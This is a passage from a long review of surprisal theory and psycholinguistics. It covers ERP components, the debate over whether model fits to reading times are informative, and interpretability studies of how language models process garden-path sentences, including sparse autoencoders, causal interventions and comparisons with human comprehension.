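The deep part predicted the P600 in two of the three experiments, while undivided surprisal did not predict it in any. Splitting surprisal helped much less with predicting the N400. *A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing* (2022), a forerunner of the theory that used the language model RoBERTa, had also linked the deep part to the P600 (*t* = 3.64) and the other part to the N400 (*t* = −6.57).

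The role-reversal result is weaker than it appears in the table. GPT-2 gave the verb nearly the same average surprisal in reversed and normal sentences (5.49 and 5.50 nats), so its probabilities alone could not have separated them. The difference must come largely from the corrections GPT-3 generated. When Li and Futrell generated the alternatives in two other ways, neither part of surprisal predicted the ERPs in this experiment. Even with the GPT-3 corrections, the simulation produced a noticeable N400 for reversed sentences, which people did not show.

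They also chose *λ* separately for each experiment by looking at the simulated pattern, so the theory could be partly fitted to results it should predict. The best evidence for the theory is the "antidote" experiment, in which the shallow part predicted the N400 with all three ways of generating alternatives and the deep part predicted the P600 with two.

If surprisal is the total effort, a larger N400 should go with a smaller P600 among words with the same surprisal. Li and Futrell found this trade-off very strongly in all three experiments. But overlap between the two potentials could produce much of it, because a negative voltage that lasts into the P600 window makes the P600 look smaller.

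Overlap also matters for the choice between Li and Futrell's theory and retrieval-integration theory. Li and Futrell predict little or no P600 for an unrelated word with no plausible alternative nearby. Retrieval-integration theory predicts a large P600, often hidden by the N400, because the word is hard to integrate. The results for the "apartment" sentence support Li and Futrell's theory before the correction for overlap and retrieval-integration theory after it, so the choice depends heavily on whether the correction is right.

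### Is there a similar split inside a model?

Li and Futrell's theory describes what readers compute, and the language models in their simulations only supply probabilities and alternative sentences. The theory could be true of people even if no language model worked that way. Krieger and colleagues suggest testing whether a model's early layers correspond to the N400 and its later layers to the P600.

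In the role-reversal example, an early layer would give "served" the same surprisal in the reversed and normal sentences, and later layers would raise it only in the reversed one. For "evaporated", surprisal would already be high in the early layer and change little in later ones. Early surprisal should then predict the N400, and the later increase should predict the P600. GPT-2 cannot show this pattern for role reversals because even its output does not distinguish the two sentences. The test therefore needs a model whose output does.

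A lens applied just before "served" shows only what the model predicts, whereas Li and Futrell's theory is about how readers represent the sentence once they have seen the word. For a closer test, researchers could train a classifier to identify who served whom from the model's state at "served". They could then check whether the classifier gives the usual roles from early layers and the literal roles from later ones.

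Nobody appears to have found such a split, and the UCL results of Kuribayashi and colleagues do not support one. With the logit lens, the earliest layers fitted both responses best. With the tuned lens, the earliest layers fitted the P600 best and the last layers fitted the N400 best, which is the opposite of the proposed order. But this is a weak test, because ordinary sentences from novels contain few words that require repair.

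Li and Futrell also used a measure based on GPT-2's internal units to test Fitz and Chang's (2019) theory that the P600 reflects learning from prediction errors. For each target word, they added up the gradients, which indicate how training on that word would change the model. The totals put the conditions in the right order in two experiments but did not reproduce the P600 pattern in the others. Because the measure combined all the layers, it could not have distinguished an early stage from a late one.

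Two findings would seriously weaken the proposal. One is that the same layers fit both responses best across many models, in sentences that reliably separate the two responses. The other is that early layers already give "served" a higher surprisal in the reversed sentence. A causal intervention would be a stricter test. If the late stage is separate, disabling the components that raise the surprisal of "served" after reversed roles should leave the surprisal of "evaporated" high. If both surprisals fell, the model would probably be using one process for both kinds of error.

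## What a good or poor fit can prove

After fine-tuning on reading times, GPT-2 reproduced most of the garden-path slowdown it had previously missed. If researchers can keep changing a model until it fits the reading data, it is hard to see how that data could count against surprisal theory. Cotterell argues that it couldn't, unless something other than the reading data determines which language model to use.

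### A language model for any pattern of difficulty

Surprisal theory requires difficulty to be a straight-line function of surprisal under some language model. Cotterell builds such a model from the difficulties themselves. Each word that could come next gets the probability

*q*(word) = exp(−difficulty) ÷ *Z*

*Z* is the sum of exp(−difficulty) over all the possible next words, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the negative logarithm gives

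surprisal = difficulty + log *Z*

Within one context, log *Z* is the same for every word, and surprisal theory allows a baseline that depends on the context. The fit is therefore perfect. Suppose that only three words could follow "The hiker found the", with invented difficulties of 1, 2 and 3:

| Word | Difficulty | exp(−difficulty) | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 | 0.408 |
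| trail | 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 | 1.408 |
| spoon | 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 2.408 |

*Z* is 0.553 and its natural logarithm is −0.592, so each surprisal equals the difficulty minus 0.592 nats. If readers had instead found "dog" hardest and "spoon" easiest, the formula would have given "spoon" a probability of 0.665 and "dog" 0.090, and the fit would have been just as good. A word's difficulty can include any reanalysis it triggers, so the formula also covers garden-path sentences.

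The probabilities of all whole sentences must also add up to 1. If ending a sentence became harder and harder as the sentence grew, some of the probability could go to sentences that never end. Cotterell proves that this cannot happen if the difficulty of ending a sentence has an upper limit. Such a limit seems realistic, because the extra time people take at the end of a sentence does not appear to grow with its length.

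The formula relies on the free baseline. It would fail if difficulty had to be strictly proportional to surprisal, because *Z* differs between contexts. But requiring strict proportionality would hardly help with a reading corpus, which records only one continuation of each context. One could still give the observed word whatever probability matches its reading time and divide the rest among words that nobody read.

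A more serious limit is that the formula requires a word's difficulty before it can assign a probability, so it can reproduce any results after the fact but predicts nothing about a sentence that nobody has read. Surprisal theory also assumes one language model for all readers, whereas the formula would give each reader a different one. Cotterell notes that this assumption is testable but does not pursue it.

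### The prediction that failed

According to Cotterell, surprisal theory used to have an independent way of choosing the model. Hale allowed only grammars because he thought people use grammatical rules directly. Later researchers mostly relied on what Cotterell calls the corpus assumption, that the right model is the distribution that produced the texts people write.

Cotterell compares this to a problem in evolutionary biology. "Survival of the fittest" is true by definition if fitness just means having many offspring. It becomes a real claim if fitness is a tendency to survive and reproduce that comes from an organism's body, behaviour and environment. Biologists can study those without counting its offspring. In the same way, researchers can estimate the statistics of text without measuring reading times.

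The strongest reply to the charge of tautology is that surprisal theory made a risky prediction under the corpus assumption. The closer a model comes to the distribution of real text, the better its surprisal should fit reading times. This held for early models, but inverse scaling then contradicted it. Cotterell accepts that the theory was testable in this form, but concludes that it has had no clear basis for choosing a model since the corpus assumption failed.

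The failure is not quite conclusive. The argument assumes that the largest models come close to the true distribution of text, rather than only as close as their design allows. A different corpus, such as recorded conversation, might still confirm the prediction. Researchers also never chose models fully independently of reading data, because they often reused the ones that had fitted best in earlier studies.

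### Remedies and replies

Cotterell's remedy is to derive the language model from facts about readers that are independent of the data the theory is meant to explain. Memory limits are the obvious choice. Hahn and colleagues (2022) modelled a reader who can retain only some of the preceding words and keeps the ones that best predict the rest of the text. They did not fit this memory model to reading times, and three experiments on nested relative clauses confirmed its predictions. However, the probabilities came from GPT-2, which was not derived from independent facts about readers.

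Another option is to train models on the amount and kind of language that children hear. With so little text, the result depends heavily on the network's design, which would need its own justification. It is also unclear why an adult's expectations should match what children hear.

Yoshida and colleagues suggest either limiting how researchers may train the model or adopting a stricter version of the theory, in which readers actually hold competing sentence structures in mind, each with its own probability. Evidence from the brain could then count against the theory.

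Researchers still have some choices to make when a model's design is independently motivated. Thamma and Heilbron took the shape of their forgetting curve from memory research, but they had to choose how steep it was. Forgetting that began immediately made the models worse at predicting text, so Thamma and Heilbron added the buffer that preserves the most recent words. They made these choices without using reading times, and the fit to reading times got worse. This result counts somewhat against the idea that limited memory explains the misfit, but the test is more informative because it could fail.

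Defenders of surprisal theory can also appeal to bounded rationality. On this view, readers' expectations match the statistics of their environment as far as their limited resources allow, and inverse scaling shows where those limits lie. Cotterell welcomes this reply but asks defenders to list the limits in advance, because otherwise any misfit could be attributed to some limit.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos held that scientists never test a theory in isolation, and that a good research programme keeps predicting new facts. Newton's law *F* = *ma*, for example, can't be tested until one specifies the forces. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers assumed another planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. Cotterell thinks recent work on surprisal looks more like the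 search for Vulcan, and gives the fine-tuning experiment as an example.

That comparison seems too harsh, because the fine-tuned models also did better on held-out sentences and on ordinary text, and a model built with Cotterell's formula could do neither. But there is no independent reason to think that the new probabilities are a reader's.

### Different computations with the same output

Many different computations could produce the right probabilities, even if everyone agreed on what those were. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) use "Surprisal" for the theory and "surprisal" for the number that a model supplies, and argue that the number cannot stand in for the theory.

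Some researchers consider it an advantage that surprisal does not depend on how a model represents language. The formula contains only a word and its context, so it should not matter whether the model uses sentence structures, meanings or vectors. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues reply that every model uses some representation to calculate surprisal. A researcher who picks a model because it fits best has therefore chosen an algorithm without giving a reason to think people use it. *What's surprising about surprisal* similarly argues that probability is an important cue to the structure of a message but cannot replace that structure.

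Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used 3,085 sentences that people had completed with a word of their own to show how much models can differ. They compared GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and RoBERTa, a model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia were strongly correlated (0.92). But when measured with the logit lens, the probability of the words people chose rose gradually across Pythia's layers, while in GPT-2 and RoBERTa it changed sharply at the last layer.

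They also checked how many of each layer's ten most probable tokens were real words. Pythia's early layers mostly produced strings of brackets and symbols, and real words became common only around the tenth layer. GPT-2 produced many real words throughout, with a dip just before the last layer. RoBERTa produced real words in its early and late layers but few in the middle ones.

Some of these differences may come from the lens. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores, so the lens naturally shows words in their early layers. Pythia uses two separate matrices, which Buxó-Lugo and colleagues themselves give as the likely reason for the symbols in its early layers. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence of different algorithms than they appear, but the general argument does not depend on them.

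Cotterell objects that the argument would count against every attempt to measure a theory at Marr's computational level. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also describe language models as black boxes, but Cotterell sees no criterion by which a transformer is a black box and a grammar is not. This objection doesn't undermine Buxó-Lugo and colleagues' practical advice that researchers should say in advance which models they consider plausible as models of a reader, and which properties of those models matter.

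Grammars provide a clearer example of different algorithms with the same output. In a probabilistic grammar, each rule has a probability. The probability that a sentence begins with a given string of words is called a prefix probability. Hale's formula for surprisal compares the prefix probabilities with and without the new word.

Jelinek and Lafferty's 1991 algorithm calculates the probability that each stretch of the text forms each type of phrase, then combines the results. Stolcke's algorithm, in *An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities*, goes through the sentence from left to right and updates the prefix probability at each word. *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities* (Nowak and Cotterell, 2023) speeds up the 1991 algorithm by taking common factors out of its sums and storing the results. For example, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5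 × 0.3 equals 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.3), but the second form needs one fewer multiplication.

For *N* words and *K* types of phrase, the number of steps grows in proportion to these expressions:

original algorithm: *N*³*K*³ + *K*⁴

faster algorithm: *N*²*K*³ + *N*³*K*²

With 20 words and 100 types of phrase, the original takes about 8.1 billion steps and the faster version takes about 480 million, ignoring constant factors. Both give every word the same surprisal, so both fit reading times equally well.

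*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as trying to explain how a model transforms and combines information across its layers. Surprisal leaves out differences in how models do this. Even with full access to a network, researchers may not be able to single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the task perfectly on its own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part.

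They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly. These networks are far simpler than language models. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn up to four tasks at once, but rose steeply with the size of the network. Reading times constrain a model much less than these tests do, because they concern only its output, and only indirectly.

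### What follows from a poor fit

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out an argument they find throughout computational neuroscience: if a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do; this model correlates with human data; therefore it does what humans do. The logic is valid, but they doubt anyone would defend the first premise if asked directly.

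If a model does what people do, it should correlate with human data. This premise is more defensible than its converse. Under it, a poor fit would prove that the model does not do what people do, but a good fit doesn't prove that it does, since models that work differently could fit too.

In practice, few researchers draw that conclusion. Guest and Martin give the example of image-recognition networks that label a photo of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for people to see. Researchers usually respond by adjusting the network or its training and still treat it as a model of human vision.

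A theory needs extra assumptions before it predicts anything about an experiment, as Robinson (2025) points out. A model that processes text as people do should fit reading times only if effort rises linearly with surprisal, reading time measures that effort, and the model has roughly the same knowledge as the readers. A poor fit shows that at least one of these assumptions is wrong or that the model doesn't process text as people do, but it doesn't show which.

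Predicted reading times can depend heavily on how effort is assumed to vary with a word's probability. Suppose a name has a probability of 0.0001 for readers but 0.01 for a model. The model's surprisal is then 6.6 bits too low, so at 3 milliseconds per bit the predicted reading time is 20 milliseconds too short. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) argue in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic* that reading time instead falls linearly as probability rises. If so, and if a word with probability 1 takes 40 milliseconds less to read than a word with probability 0, the same error shortens the prediction by only 0.4 milliseconds. Most of the evidence supports the logarithmic relationship, but the case against large models as models of readers depends on that relationship.

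Reading times don't test claims about the model alone. Suppose someone claims that GPT-2's state at layer 8 holds the information that "dog" could be the subject of a new clause. That could be true or false whether GPT-2's surprisal matches reading times perfectly or greatly underestimates how long people spend on "was". Reading times become relevant only if someone also claims that readers go through the same step. A poor fit could then count against that added claim, but not against the claim about layer 8.

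### Tests that rule more out

Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a good fit means little unless we also know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether any of them was plausible. For instance, the fit of a model's vectors to reading times looked less impressive once researchers found that untrained networks fitted well too.

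Fixing the prediction in advance is the simplest way to make a fit more informative. Huang and colleagues did this by using ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds. A fit is less informative when a researcher tries many models, layers and lenses and reports the best one, because the theory has had many more chances to succeed.

Predicting the size of an effect is riskier than predicting its direction. Timkey and colleagues found that limiting the number of analyses increased the predicted garden-path effect, but the predicted size was still wrong. If they had tested only the direction, the limit would have counted as a success.

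Differences between measures can test surprisal theory even when nobody knows the reader's probabilities. In the restaurant experiment, no single set of surprisal values could match both the P600 and the N400 to "menu", so Cotterell's formula would need a separate model for each response. But researchers could still make the theory fit by assuming a higher baseline for the P600 after "left", so they also have to fix the baseline.

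Testing a model on new constructions shows whether it has learned something general. The fine-tuned GPT-2 models partly passed this test with garden-path sentences. Fine-tuning on relative clauses largely failed, though Yoshida and colleagues leave open whether more data, or more varied data, would help.

Even a model that passed all these tests might use a different algorithm from readers, because most of the tests concern only its probabilities. Telling algorithms apart requires a measure that depends on how the model arrives at a probability. Riccio and Maturo's resolution depth is one attempt, since it can differ between two words with the same final surprisal. Its effect on reading times is small and varies between corpora, so it is not yet strong evidence about whether a model and readers use the same algorithm.

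### Human data as ground truth

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the reference answers researchers use to score a model. Reading data can serve as ground truth for how long the participants in a particular study spent on each word, as measured by that study's method.

Even this depends on careful records. More than 120 papers have cited Natural Stories, whose original release misaligned reading times and words by one word. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that researchers should have asked why surprisal predicted reading times so well when they were matched to the wrong words. This may be partly because most regressions also include the surprisal of the preceding words, which could have absorbed some of the error.

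Reading times are indirect evidence of what readers expect. People's guesses at the next word are more direct evidence, but only for fairly predictable words.

Human data are also the wrong standard for how well a model predicts text, because the correct answer is the next word in the text. Llama 3 would have to predict the astronomer's name less well to match the people who could not guess it.

A model's computation is the ground truth for claims about what happens inside it. Researchers can record every internal state, run the same sentence again under identical conditions, and change one state to see what happens to the output.

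## Testing claims about features and circuits

To test a claim about a feature, researchers have to find the feature among the hundreds or thousands of numbers in a model's state, then change it while leaving the rest of the model alone. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, did both for garden-path sentences, so we can compare their findings about the models with what psycholinguists know about readers.

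### Sparse autoencoders

The simplest place to look for a feature is a single neuron, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Hanna and Mueller cite one that responds to song meanings, objects in containers and historical dates. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ)

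*x̂* = *W*_d*f* + *b*_d

Here *x* is the original vector and *f* is the long list, in which each entry is one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line rebuilds the original vector from the features, and *x̂* is the result. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the vectors *b* to minimise

squared difference between *x* and *x̂* + *λ* × sum of the feature values

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, trained autoencoders on GPT-2 XL. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, about 50 of which were active at a time.

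Researchers infer what a feature represents from the passages that activate it most, so its label is an interpretation. The features also depend on the autoencoder, since a larger one may split a feature into several narrower ones. A narrow feature may also take over some of the cases that a general one should cover. A researcher who disables "the object feature" may therefore disable only part of what the model uses to represent objects.

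### Causal interventions

*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) compares causal interventions to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain area does from what patients lose when it is damaged. In a language model, a researcher can disable a feature by setting it to zero, rebuild the state and let the later layers run as usual. The researcher can also hold a feature at a chosen value, or copy a state from the model's run on one text into its run on another, which is called activation patching. For example, a researcher can copy states from a run in which the model correctly names Paris as the capital of France into a run on a different question and see whether the answer changes.

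Interventions can mislead because forcing a component to a set value may put the model into a state it never reaches on real text. The components may also matter only for the sentences used to find them. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) raises this second problem and reports that amplifying the components improved the models' accuracy on separate tests of grammar, which is some evidence that the components have a more general role.

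### The features behind a garden path

Hanna and Mueller mainly studied Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and also used Gemma 2 2B (about two billion). Autoencoders were publicly available for both. They used 72 sentences, 24 for each of the three standard types of garden path. They cut each sentence off just before the disambiguating word and compared the probabilities of two possible next tokens. In "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, while "was" fits the reading in which "the bill" begins the main clause. For "The guitarist knew the song", they compared a full stop with "was".

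The researchers checked this measure by changing the verb. "Rejected" needs an object, so it allows only the first reading, while "arrived" cannot take one, so it allows only the second. Pythia's probabilities shifted toward the allowed reading in both cases. With the ambiguous verbs, it favoured the misleading reading in the "signed" sentences (NP/Z) and the correct one in the "knew" sentences (NP/S). This agrees with the human data, in which NP/S sentences cause the smallest slowdown. The researchers had to drop the third type (MV/RR) because neither token was probable enough to measure the model's preference, so the study does not cover the sentences that slow people down most.

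The next step was to find the features that influenced the preference, defined as

*m* = *p*(token for the misleading reading) − *p*("was")

Disabling tens of thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so Hanna and Mueller estimated each effect from the slope of *m*:

effect ≈ feature's value × change in *m* per unit of the feature

If a feature has a value of 0.5 and *m* changes by 0.4 per unit of the feature, the estimated effect is 0.2. The researchers averaged the slope over several values between zero and the feature's actual value, since a single slope can be far off when the relationship is curved. Features with an effect above 0.1 made up the model's "circuit" for the task, which had 65 features for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S. They labelled all of these features by hand because language models labelled syntactic features poorly.

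Most of the features were word detectors in the earliest layers. One responded only to "the", and it affected the model's preference between the two readings even though "the" is equally compatible with both. Features in the upper layers were more like grammatical categories. One was active at possible ends of subordinate clauses, another on the subjects of embedded clauses, and a third mainly on objects and on nouns after prepositions. Some features had no clear interpretation, and Hanna and Mueller left those out of the later analyses.

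The circuits are far from complete. To measure how much of the model's preference a circuit reproduces, Hanna and Mueller calculated its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit only − preference with no features) ÷ (preference of the full model − preference with no features)

A value of 1 would mean that the circuit behaves like the full model. The NP/S circuit scored 0.20. The NP/Z circuit scored 3.48, so it greatly exaggerates the preference, probably because it lacks features that normally push the other way. Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma.

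Hanna and Mueller then tested the labelled features by changing their values. At "bill" in the NP/Z sentences, they set the subject features to 2 and the object features to 0. They used the same method to move the end of the subordinate clause from "bill" back to "signed". These changes switched Pythia's preference from the comma to "was". The opposite changes made it favour the misleading reading in the NP/S sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

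This is good evidence that the features can control the prediction. It is weaker evidence about how much they normally contribute, because a value of 2 is several times the average of 0.27 to 0.41 that the researchers measured on ambiguous sentences. The random control was also a weak comparison, because most features are inactive on any given word and setting a random one to zero usually changes nothing.

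People also seem to combine grammar with shallower cues, since they read common word sequences more easily even when surprisal is the same. But nobody has shown that people and Pythia rely on the same shallow cues, and it would be strange if the word "the" affected which of two interpretations a human reader chose.

### One reading or two at once

If Pythia represented only one reading of an ambiguous sentence, only the features for that reading should be active. Hanna and Mueller found that, on average, more than half of the features for each reading were active. So features for both readings must have been active together in at least some sentences, though the averages do not show how often.

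They also trained classifiers to predict the grammatical relation between the verb and the final noun from the model's states. In every layer except the last, where they performed poorly, the classifiers gave both readings a moderate probability. This is less direct evidence for the same conclusion, because the spread in probability may come from the classifier's own uncertainty.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether people do the same. According to Timkey and colleagues, serial theories hold that readers keep one analysis at a time, while parallel theories hold that they keep several, and some parallel theories set a fixed limit on the number. Reading times do not easily settle this, because if half of the readers adopt one analysis of "signed the bill" and half adopt the other, the average can look like that of a single reader who holds both. Researchers can avoid this problem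 with a language model by inspecting its state on a single run.

So the finding about Pythia is not yet evidence for or against its resemblance to people. Even if people keep only one analysis, this difference would probably not explain why models underpredict the garden-path slowdown, since the models in Timkey and colleagues' experiment underpredicted it however many analyses they kept.

Hanna and Mueller add that representing two readings is different from recognising that a sentence is ambiguous. A model could have subject and object features active at the same word without any mechanism that treats them as competing alternatives.

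### Are the features reused for questions?

After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", people often answer yes to "Did the boy feed the chicken?", although the sentence means that somebody fed the chicken to the boy. Christianson and colleagues showed in 2001 that such misreadings can persist after the sentence ends.

Hanna and Mueller asked the models similar questions about the NP/S and NP/Z sentences. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half. Pythia scored 50%, often because it gave the same answer to every question. Gemma answered 83.3% of the NP/S questions and 70.9% of the NP/Z questions correctly, so they used Gemma for the rest of the analysis.

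The researchers tested whether the model repairs its earlier analysis or builds a new one. If it repairs the old one, the subject and object features that shaped its next-word prediction should also influence its answer. If it builds a new one, the answer should depend on new syntactic features. They found little sign of either. The features that mattered for the answers barely overlapped with those that mattered for the prediction (0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z), and changing the subject and object features hardly affected accuracy. The most influential features for the answers had little to do with syntax. Some promoted "yes" and were active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

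A general push towards "yes" cannot explain Gemma's 83.3% accuracy, because half of the correct answers were "no". Something in the model must distinguish the questions, and the method may have missed it. The method ranks features by their effect on *p*("yes") − *p*("no"), so a feature that promotes "yes" in every question ranks high even if it does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. A better test would compare two questions about the same sentence and look for features whose effect differs between them. Hanna and Mueller also say they cannot rule out a syntactic reanalysis circuit.

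If this result holds, people and models can make the same mistake for different reasons. The usual explanation for people's mistakes is that the first reading stays in memory. But in Gemma, the features for the first reading barely affect the answer, so its mistakes must mostly have another cause.

### The same questions for people and models

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) compares how well people and 31 models answered the same comprehension questions about four types of garden path and three other difficult structures. Each person read one sentence, word by word at two words per second, and had five seconds to answer one question about it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for GPT-5, the newest model tested, when GPT-5 had little time to "think" (generate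 intermediate text before answering). The last column shows the change in percentage points when GPT-5 could think for longer.

| Structure | Example | People | GPT-5 | With more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject or object | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | 13.3 | 32 | +55 |
| Noun or verb | The complex houses married soldiers | 18.5 | 45 | +36 |
| NP/S | The policeman saw the lights were off | 29.7 | 45 | +47 |
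| Reduced relative | The chef hired last month worked overtime | 41.7 | 65 | +29 |
| Several negations | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | 28.0 | 83 | −1 |
| Double embedding | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat | 32.3 | 98 | 0 |
| Similar nouns | The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain | 36.9 | 100 | −1 |

People found all seven structures hard. GPT-5 with little thinking had trouble mainly with the garden paths, where it averaged 46.8%, compared with 93.7% on the other three structures. Across all 31 models, accuracy differed from human accuracy by 17 percentage points on average for garden paths and by 33 to 37 points for the other structures. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that the other structures strain memory, which models have more of, whereas a garden path requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. One could test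 this with Hanna and Mueller's method by checking whether the object features stay active after the disambiguating word, and whether switching them off at that point corrects the answers.

The absolute scores of models and people are hard to compare. The models had the whole sentence available when they answered, while people could not look back and were marked wrong if they took longer than five seconds. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. For example, a policeman who saw that the lights were off may well have seen the lights. In the published examples for all four garden-path types, the correct answer is "no", so a general tendency to say "yes" would look like a misreading.

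Amouyal and colleagues partly controlled for this by asking the same questions about unambiguous versions of the sentences. People and models of intermediate ability did worse on the difficult versions, but the weakest models did badly on both versions and the strongest did well on both. In an earlier paper, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) also had models paraphrase garden-path sentences and generate pictures of them. The results were similar to those from the questions, so a bias towards "yes" is unlikely to explain all of the errors.

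The ranking of the seven structures was also closer to the human ranking in larger models, with a correlation of up to 0.93. This resemblance is in the models' errors, and Gemma's answers suggest that it need not extend to the features behind them.

### Words, references and planned rhymes

Garden paths are a favourable case because psycholinguists had studied them for decades before anyone looked for the related features in language models. Other interpretability claims are less closely connected to human data.

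One claim is that models assemble words from tokens in their early layers. Hanna and Mueller's early word detectors fit this claim, but a detector for "the" is not evidence of assembly, because "the" is a single token. The evidence has to come from words made of several tokens. Readers see letters and spaces rather than tokens, so the claim yields no prediction about them without the further assumption that the early layers correspond to visual word recognition. Hayakawa and Saggion start from the finding that surprisal from shallow layers fits fast reading measures better. This finding does not test that correspondence, because surprisal depends on the model's prediction before it receives the word. The model's state after it receives the word would be more relevant.

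A second claim is that a model resolves references at an identifiable point. After "Mary pushed Sue. The poor girl", most people take the girl to be Sue. A researcher could look for where a model makes this connection by running it on both this text and "Sue pushed Mary. The poor girl", then copying the state at "girl" from one run to the other, one layer at a time. If the model resolves the reference at one point, there should be a layer at which copying starts to change who the model treats as the victim.

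The human evidence on reference is indirect. Kajikawa and colleagues, who found that hiding repeated mentions reduced the benefit of long contexts, also compared the benefit across types of words. Extending the context from 2 tokens to as many as 1,023 lowered surprisal most for proper names, but it did not reliably improve the fit to reading times for those words. The fit did improve for other types, including other nouns, verbs and numerals.

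The third claim is that models plan words ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green".

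The intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which is strong evidence of planning in this case. Reading data are a poor match for the claim, because the model was composing a line and readers are not. Faster reading of "rabbit" at the end of the line would show only that readers found the word predictable, and a model could predict it without planning. A better comparison would be where people pause when they make up a second line themselves.

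| Claim about the model | Prediction for human data if people do something similar | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It builds words from tokens in early layers | For words of several tokens only, states after the assembly step predict first fixations better than states before it | Disabling the early word features does not affect later predictions, or later layers still need the separate tokens |
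| It resolves references at an identifiable point | For words after "the poor girl", surprisal from layers after that point fits reading times better, but not when the text hides who was pushed | Copying the state changes the outcome a little at many layers, or not at all |
| It plans rhymes ahead | People composing a second line pause before it, and brain recordings show the rhyme word before they say it | Suppressing the planned word at the line break does not change how the line ends |

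Only the middle column needs human participants, and a failed prediction there would leave the claim about the model as it was.

### Disabling features and refitting

To connect features more closely to human data, researchers could choose a set of features in advance, such as the object features, and disable them while the model processes a text that people have read. They would then recompute each word's surprisal, refit the regression and measure how much the fit to reading times changed.

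A drop in fit would mean little by itself, because disabling almost anything makes a model predict differently. The effect could also go the other way. Larger models often fit reading times worse than smaller ones, so damaging a large model might improve its fit whichever features one removes. The comparison therefore needs random sets of features that harm next-word prediction by the same amount:

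specific effect = fit gain without the chosen features − average fit gain without the matched random features

Here is an invented example, with fit gains in thousandths of a nat per word:

| Model | Perplexity | Fit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30 | 10 |
| Object features disabled | 33 | 7 |
| Same number of random features disabled | 30.1 | 10 |
| More random features disabled, until the harm is equal | 33 | 9 |

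The object features seem to account for a loss of 3 when the result is compared with the third row. The comparison with the fourth row indicates that a third of that loss comes from general damage, which leaves a specific effect of −2. If the fourth row had also shown a gain of 7, the specific effect would be zero.

Equal perplexity may not make the comparison fair, because a random set that mainly affects rare names could improve the fit to reading times, while one that affects common verbs could reduce it. Researchers should therefore match the increase in perplexity separately for frequent and rare words, and measure it on a different text from the one used for the reading times.

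The experiment would also need a lot of data. Suppose that disabling the object features doubles the probability of "was" after "signed the bill". The word's surprisal then falls by 1 bit, and at 2 milliseconds per bit, its predicted reading time falls by 2 milliseconds. The human slowdown in such sentences is about 150 milliseconds and varies greatly from sentence to sentence, so 24 sentences would hardly be enough to detect the change.

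The experiment would test separately whether the object features lower the model's probability of "was" and whether they make its expectations more like a reader's. The intervention answers the first question without reading times. If the probability does not change, the claim fails for those sentences, however the fit changes. If it does change, the claim holds, even if the fit to human data is no worse than with random features. In that case, the features would affect the model's expectations without making them more like a reader's.

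A specific drop in fit would be evidence that the model's expectations resemble the reader's, but people could arrive at the same expectations by other steps. The result could still be useful for studying people. Millière (2024) argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that causal interventions on models trained under controlled conditions can help constrain hypotheses about human linguistic competence. A feature that specifically improves the fit would suggest a hypothesis to test in an experiment with readers.

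### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to have carried out all of these steps. *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) comes close to completing the first half of them. It identified attention heads (the parts of a layer that collect information from earlier tokens) that favour plausible nouns over implausible ones, removed them one after another, and recomputed surprisal after each removal.

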